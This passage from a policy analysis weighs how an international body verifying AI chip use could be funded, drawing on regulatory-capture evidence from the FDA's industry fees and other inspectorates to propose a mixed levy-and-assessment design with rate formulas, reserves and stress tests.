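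Approving more drugs does little to raise the FDA's fee income, because the law sets the total by a formula and the agency then works out what each company owes. Bio.News' *What is PDUFA*, an explanation from the biotech industry's trade association, says that about 20 percent of the drug fees come from new applications and 80 percent from annual charges on products already approved. One more approved drug therefore mainly lowers the fee on all the others. A chip levy whose rate members recalculated every year would work in much the same way. The FDA's total can still grow with its workload, so its activity and income are still weakly linked.

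Renewal gives companies more influence. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before it votes, the FDA and the industry negotiate how much companies will pay and what the agency will do in return. The results go into a letter that commits the FDA to deadlines and other goals. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who calls the system "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

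Another round of negotiations began in late 2025, ahead of the present programme's expiry in September 2027, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. At a meeting that December, the industry presented its own proposal for funding the agency. The only attendees listed in the minutes (FDA, 2025) were nine officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex. The FDA cannot easily abandon these talks, because it would have to lay off many of its reviewers if the fees ended.

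#### Evidence that the fees affect decisions

Critics say the companies have used this position to weaken the agency's standards. In the 2012 renewal, manufacturers negotiated for the FDA to consider evidence from outside conventional controlled trials, according to *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. The National Center for Health Research complains in *NCHR Written Comments on the Reauthorization of PDUFA* that part of the letter lists many steps to help companies win approval but does not mention solid evidence that drugs are safe and effective.

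The article from the Petrie-Flom Center also attributes the approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, to capture. The FDA approved it against the advice of its expert committee, and the manufacturer later withdrew it. The approval showed poor judgement, but it is weak evidence that fees capture the regulator, because patients' groups also pressed for approval and the FDA turns down other drugs from companies that pay the same fees.

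The evidence on drug safety is similarly mixed. ASBMB's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?* reports that approvals took eight months in 2018 and that serious safety problems after approval have become more common as reviews have become faster. Hurried reviews could explain the increase, but American patients now also often get drugs first, so problems that doctors might once have discovered abroad appear in the United States after approval.

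The FDA's fees have also had benefits. Before 1992 the agency had too few reviewers, and patients waited longer for new drugs. In a 2021 study cited by BioSpace, Americans got new cancer drugs a median of 227 days before Europeans. The fees may not explain this gap, because the European Medicines Agency also gets most of its income from drug companies. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says the FDA has also expanded its safety work on drugs already in use, but accepts that deadlines could put pressure on reviewers at the end of a review.

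None of these findings separates the effect of the fees from that of other changes in the same years. They support a narrower claim than many critics make, which is that negotiating the terms of the fees has given companies influence over the agency's priorities, especially speed. They do not show that the fees buy approval for particular drugs.

The Yale health policy experts whom Hayes describes want to keep the fees and give the public a larger role in the negotiations. The Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report would abolish the fees because of "corporate capture". The National Law Review notes that the report does not say clearly what would replace the money. The Yale experts have the better argument, because the agency could stop bargaining with the industry and still keep the income.

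Chip companies would probably ask for deadlines too. They might want the body to approve every transfer of chips within a fixed time, or to settle every suspected violation within a week. Some deadlines would be reasonable, since idle data centres lose a lot of money. But a deadline is dangerous if an inspector who needs more time has to approve the transfer or drop the investigation when it passes.

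### Which features predict capture

The table compares the five cases by the powers that companies or inspected states had. "Income tied to activity" means that the inspectors' income grew with the number of companies, products or inspections they handled.

| Case | Could choose the inspector? | Paid the inspector directly? | Had a say over the fee or terms? | Income tied to activity? | What happened |
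|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| OTS | Yes, by changing licence | Yes | Indirectly, by threatening to leave | Yes | No formal action against Washington Mutual |
| FDA | No | Yes | Yes, every five years | Weakly | Influence over priorities |
| Seabed Authority | Only with American help | Yes | No, members decide | Yes | Disputed, but it investigated a contractor |
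| OPCW | No | Yes, for some inspections | No, the treaty decides | Yes | Late payment |

Whether companies choose their own inspectors is the best predictor of capture. In the two worst cases they did, and this gave inspectors a reason to be lenient towards the company that chose them. In Gujarat, this incentive was strong enough to defeat rotation and licensing rules that looked strict on paper.

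Direct payment by itself predicts capture much less well, because it occurs in all five cases. It becomes dangerous when the payer can also dismiss the inspector or withhold the money after a bad report. Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC's inspections, but Iraq had no say over the money or the inspectors, and nobody seriously suggests that the funding made the inspectors lenient.

The second risk is giving the industry a say over the fee. At the FDA, this influenced what the whole agency worked on, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a favour to one company. A chip verification body could have only honest inspectors and still have agreed with Nvidia to visit too few sites.

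The evidence is weakest on whether income tied to the industry's activity captures inspectors. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the International Seabed Authority and the OPCW all had such income, with very different results, and none of the cases isolates its effect. Such income still gives a verification body an incentive to favour the industry, but recalculating the levy rate each year would remove most of that incentive.

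These five cases cannot settle whether industry payment captures inspectors. Only Gujarat had a control group, and the OTS is well known because a bank it supervised failed. The other bodies may have done favours that nobody discovered. None of them depended on one company for 90 percent of its money, as a chip verification body would depend on Nvidia, so such a body would be well outside the range of this evidence.

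State contributions can create the same conflicts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first pay the inspectors and also be the main subjects of inspection. Nvidia would have no comparable control under a levy if governments set the rate without its consent.

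## Combining a levy with assessments, and rules for controlling the fund

A verification body could draw half its income from assessed contributions and half from a chip levy. If it had saved a year's budget, it could lose either source for two years without dismissing any inspectors. But the United States could disrupt both sources at once, because it pays the largest share on the IAEA's scale and is home to the company that would pay most of a levy. With a budget of $500 million, a complete American refusal would cost the mixed body about $238 million a year, compared with $125 million for a body that relied on assessments alone.

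### Organisations that mix their income

Curl wants an AI body to combine compulsory contributions with income of its own. According to Curl, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, covered 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget with filing fees, publication sales and similar charges. For an AI body, Curl suggests that audits of about 45 AI companies, at roughly $200,000 each, could bring in some $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $500 million budget, so charges for services could not replace a levy.

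The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, shows what can happen when one of two funding sources fails. It was meant to be funded by a share of the carbon credits from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) and by donations. As income from the credits dwindled, donations did not make up the difference. Governments pledged $134.93 million for 2025 against a target of $300 million, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). Assessed contributions would have been a more reliable second source, although the IAEA's experience shows that they can arrive very late.

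A simpler mixture would have no levy and would base each country's contribution on the number of chips registered there. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, similarly bases each member's compulsory contribution on the size of its merchant fleet. Countries with more chips to inspect would pay more, and no legislature would have to pass a new tax. The United States would probably owe much more than a quarter of the budget unless members capped its share, as Curl recommends. The money would still come from governments, so it could arrive late.

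### A working design

The table gives seven rules for a mixed fund. Governments could change any of them, though some would be much harder to change than others.

| Rule | Reason | Who could still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Members set the budget from the number of sites and checks, whatever the levy is expected to yield | Staff gain nothing when companies sell more chips | Members, at each budget vote |
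| A formula sets the levy rate every year, up to a maximum in the treaty | Companies have no rate to bargain over | The parties, by amending the treaty; any government, by repealing its own levy law |
| Surplus fills the reserve, then lowers the rate | The body does not grow just because chip sales do | Members, unless the rule is in the treaty |
| Companies have no vote on spending, and a state's vote does not depend on what it pays | Payment buys no say over inspections | The parties, by amending the treaty |
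| Inspectors are the body's own staff, and the director assigns them without regard to who paid | No payer can get a friendlier inspector | The director, in practice; members, by funding too few posts |
| An outside auditor checks the accounts and publishes the results | Members and companies can see where the money went | Members, who choose the auditor |
| Member states pay the start-up costs | The levy yields nothing until national laws are in force | Any government, by not paying |

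The rule about votes works fully only for companies, because governments would both pay half the budget and vote on it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote regardless of its contribution, but large contributors to a chip body would worry about being outvoted by small ones. A reasonable compromise would let members vote on the total budget but not on which sites to inspect. If they could not agree on a total, the previous year's budget would continue, adjusted for inflation. Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues has no such fallback.

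If the budget is based on inspection needs, the body's staff might exaggerate those needs when calculating them. The outside auditor should therefore check the counts of sites and visits as well as the accounts.

#### How the rate would adjust

The formula could be very short:

levy rate = (levy's share of the budget + payment into the reserve) ÷ value of chip sales

Suppose the levy must supply $250 million of a $500 million budget, and the target for the reserve is $500 million. The formula adds as much as $250 million a year until the reserve is full, then subtracts any excess over the target. It uses sales from the previous four quarters.

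| Situation | Reserve | Chip sales | Levy must raise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of the levy | 0 | $400 billion | $500 million | 0.125% |
| Reserve full | $500 million | $400 billion | $250 million | 0.063% |
| After a year in which sales rose 20% | $550 million | $480 billion | $200 million | 0.042% |
| After a year in which sales halved | $375 million | $200 billion | $375 million | 0.188% |

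Companies would dislike a rate that rises when their sales fall, but even 0.188 percent is only $58 on a $31,000 chip. If the treaty set a maximum of 0.5 percent, the levy could supply its $250 million until annual sales fell below $50 billion, an eighth of the current level.

Basing the levy rate on past sales instead of a forecast prevents wishful thinking, although the rate then lags behind a sudden fall in sales. The UN climate secretariat expected the CDM to earn $7 million in 2025. It earned $1.25 million, according to UNFCCC's *Status of CDM-MAP 2024–2025 implementation*.

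#### Returning only money that exists

A rule that returns surpluses to members can do harm if it counts money they never paid. For about 80 years, the UN had to credit its members for unspent funds even if it had never received the money. If members owed $100 million but paid only $80 million, and the UN spent all $80 million, it still had to take the "unspent" $20 million off the next year's bills. In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns only surpluses backed by cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). A chip body should follow the new rule from the start.

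#### What an audit can catch

An outside audit can show that an inspectorate recorded its money properly, but not that it had enough money. India's state auditor, which audits the IAEA, gave the agency's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that it found them reliable. Unpaid contributions to the agency more than doubled that year.

Internal auditors look more closely at how the work is done. In seven of the eight audits they completed at the IAEA in 2025, they found that some improvement was needed, according to the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), and the agency drew up a plan to manage its safeguards work better. A chip body would need both kinds of audit. It should probably not take its outside auditor from the United States or China, since it would mainly inspect those countries' data centres.

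#### Paying for the first inspections

Inspectors would have to count the existing stock of chips immediately, before most legislatures had passed a levy, so the body would need to start with government money, as the CDM did. UNFCCC (2005) records governments' concern about a "lack of adequate and predictable funding" in that early period and its effect on the mechanism's support services.

In a mixed system, members would already owe half the budget as assessed contributions. In the first year, they could also cover the other half with a compulsory loan of $250 million. The levy could repay the loan over five years at $50 million a year, which would add 0.0125 percentage points to the levy rate at present sales. Repayment has a precedent, as Adaptation Fund (2009) lists reimbursements to governments for their contributions. A loan is easier to defend in a parliament than a gift, but governments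 would bear the loss if the levy never started.

### When a government keeps the levy

Suppose the US government collects $175 million from Nvidia for the verification body and does not pass it on. Nvidia has met its obligation and should not have to pay twice, so the treaty should make the government liable for the missing money, with interest. In the meantime, the body would draw on its reserve to keep inspecting.

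The treaty could also count the missing levy as arrears when deciding whether a state may vote. In a mixed body the United States would owe $62.5 million a year in assessed contributions. Under the IAEA's rule it would lose its vote when its debt reached two years' contributions, or $125 million. If withheld levy money counted towards that debt, the United States would reach the limit in less than nine months.

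The United States might refuse to sign such a rule because it would be effective. In a council that acts by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that lost its vote would also lose its veto. A milder penalty would stop the registration of new chips in that country until the government had paid. Either penalty should allow for governments that cannot pay. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees instead of expelling the country.

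#### Payment before registration

Until 2018, the CDM issued carbon credits first and required payment only before the owner moved them. Many owners did not move their credits, and unpaid charges grew to $60.9 million. The CDM then began to require payment with each request for credits, and the debt stopped growing. Owners still owed $46.4 million at the end of 2025, about six times what the CDM spent that year. Most of this will probably never be paid, because governments have decided to cancel any credits still unpaid on 1 July 2027.

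A chip body could avoid this problem by registering a new chip only after its levy had been paid. The rule would work best if payers sent the levy directly to the international account, because a government could still keep money that passed through its treasury.

### How much to keep in reserve

Inspectorates need working capital to cover the months before late contributions arrive, and a reserve to replace income that never arrives.

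The IAEA's Working Capital Fund is €15.21 million, enough for less than 13 days of its regular budget. The IAEA calls the fund's inability to cover an average month "a significant risk to the Agency". Raising the fund to one-twelfth of the budget, as proposed, would take another €21.6 million. Members pay into the fund through advances, so some of the extra money would have to come from governments that pay their contributions late. The EU expects talks on the details in 2027, while the G-77 and China said in February 2026 only that they looked forward to discussing the options.

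For a body with a $500 million budget, one-twelfth would be about $42 million. That would help if a payment came a few weeks late, but not if the body lost a year of income.

The CDM's larger savings have lasted through a further fall in its income. In 2009 it received an average of $2.9 million a month (UNFCCC 2009), more than twice its income for the whole of 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it spent $13 million more than it received, but did not need to draw on its $45 million reserve.

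### A stress test

The test compares three ways to fund a $500 million budget. In the first, assessed contributions pay for everything, and the largest payer owes 25 percent. In the second, a levy pays for everything, and one company supplies 70 percent of it, which is less than Nvidia's present share of sales. The third raises half the budget from each source on the same terms and starts with a full $500 million reserve. The test applies one shock at a time, and members do not change the levy rate or the contributions while it lasts. All figures are in millions of dollars.

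| Shock | Assessments only: loss | Levy only: loss | Half from each: loss before reserve | Half from each: loss after reserve | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer stops for a year | 125 | 350 | 175 | 0 | 325 |
| Value of chip sales halves for a year | 0 | 250 | 125 | 0 | 375 |
| Chip production stops for two years | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

If the body were funded only by a levy, one company's refusal to pay would cost it 70 percent of its income, and a halt in production would leave it with no income. A body funded by both a levy and assessments survives each shock, but a two-year halt uses up its savings just as production resumes. An annual registration fee on installed chips would reduce its losses during a halt.

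The comparison overstates the mixed body's advantage, because only that body has a reserve. With the same $500 million reserve, the levy-only body would survive the first two shocks and fall $500 million short in the third. The assessments-only body would survive all three with at least $375 million left, and two of the shocks could not have hurt it even without a reserve. The reserve therefore protects the mixed body more than the mix of funding sources does.

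The better argument for a levy is that it could fill the reserve. The IAEA's members have left it with less than two weeks of working capital, and they would probably not contribute an extra year's budget for emergencies. A levy of 0.125 percent could supply half the budget and fill a $500 million reserve in two years.

Combining a levy with assessments also helps if governments stop paying their contributions for a long time but let the levy continue. The United States and China together owe about 44 percent of contributions on the IAEA's scale. If both stopped paying, a body funded only by assessments, with a full reserve, would run out of money in about two years and three months. The mixed body would last about four and a half years.

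#### Shocks that come together

The table leaves out the case where one government blocks both sources. If the United States withheld its contribution of $62.5 million a year and also stopped Nvidia's payments of $175 million a year, the mixed body's reserve would last about 25 months, or 21 months if Nvidia's market share were 90 percent, the highest estimate. With the same reserve, a body funded only by assessments could operate without the United States for four years. Adding a levy increases one government's power to damage the body, unless companies in several countries or factories outside the United States pay the levy.

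A war over Taiwan could be worse, because it might stop most chip production while the United States and China both refused to contribute. Over two years the mixed body would lose $500 million from the levy and $220 million in contributions. Even after spending its reserve, it would be $220 million short, more than a fifth of its planned spending. Governments might also want more inspections in such a crisis, when they would suspect each other of hiding chips.

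The test also ignores inflation and delays within a year, and it assumes that the reserve is full when the shock arrives. But it overstates the cost of a long slump in sales. The formula would raise the rate after the first year, so a five-year slump would not cost five times as much as a one-year slump.

### Is a mixed system worth negotiating?

A mixed system would require governments to agree on a scale of contributions, a levy base, a way to collect the levy and the share each source should provide. Disagreement about any of these could delay the rest. Even after governments agree on a levy, disputes over who manages the money can delay it. Governments have agreed that the Adaptation Fund should receive 5 percent of the carbon credits from the mechanism that replaced the CDM, but the fund first needs new arrangements with its trustee, the World Bank. According to IIED's *Putting pledges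 into practice*, governments disagreed about membership and about wording from two climate treaties, and put off the decision again at their November 2025 summit.

Negotiators could limit the delay by starting with assessed contributions and writing the legal authority for a levy into the treaty. Inspections could then begin before the levy did. But governments might never introduce the levy, particularly if the body seemed to be managing without it. A fixed starting date in the treaty would help, though any country could still fail to pass the law needed to collect the levy.

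#### Keeping governments out of the reserve

Governments might want to spend a reserve as large as a year's budget on other things. The Security Council did this with UNMOVIC's savings, and in November 2025 governments moved $26.8 million from the CDM's trust fund to its successor. They also limited the CDM's remaining spending to $8.3 million and asked it to save as much of that as possible for the Adaptation Fund. This was a sensible use of money that a closing organisation no longer needed, and the CDM still had $42.4 million. But it shows that the governments that control a levy's fund, rather than the companies that paid into it, decide how its savings are used.

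The treaty could allow withdrawals only to replace lost income, and require a large majority for any exception. The reserve target also gives some protection, because once the reserve is full, any further surplus lowers the levy rate for companies. Neither rule would stop a government from using a large reserve as an excuse to withhold money, as the CFPB's acting head did in 2025. The obligation to pay should therefore continue however much the body has saved.

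#### Spending without a yearly fight

The CDM's record gives some support to the worry that automatic funding makes an organisation careless. In 2025 it planned for 300 requests to issue credits to individual projects but received 35, and its income fell by two-thirds. It still spent $7.7 million, slightly more than the year before. Governments then ended special payments to its board members and told the board to meet online, once or twice a year.

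The CDM did cut its spending by a third in 2024, and it had to keep its registry running no matter how few requests arrived. But an organisation that had to ask for its money every year would probably have moved its board meetings online sooner.

In a mixed system, governments would have a reason to watch spending because they would pay half of every increase. They could also review the whole budget every two or three years, and should be able to use the review to close offices and cut posts that inspectors no longer need. The levy should not expire at each review, because companies could then bargain over its renewal, as they do at the FDA.
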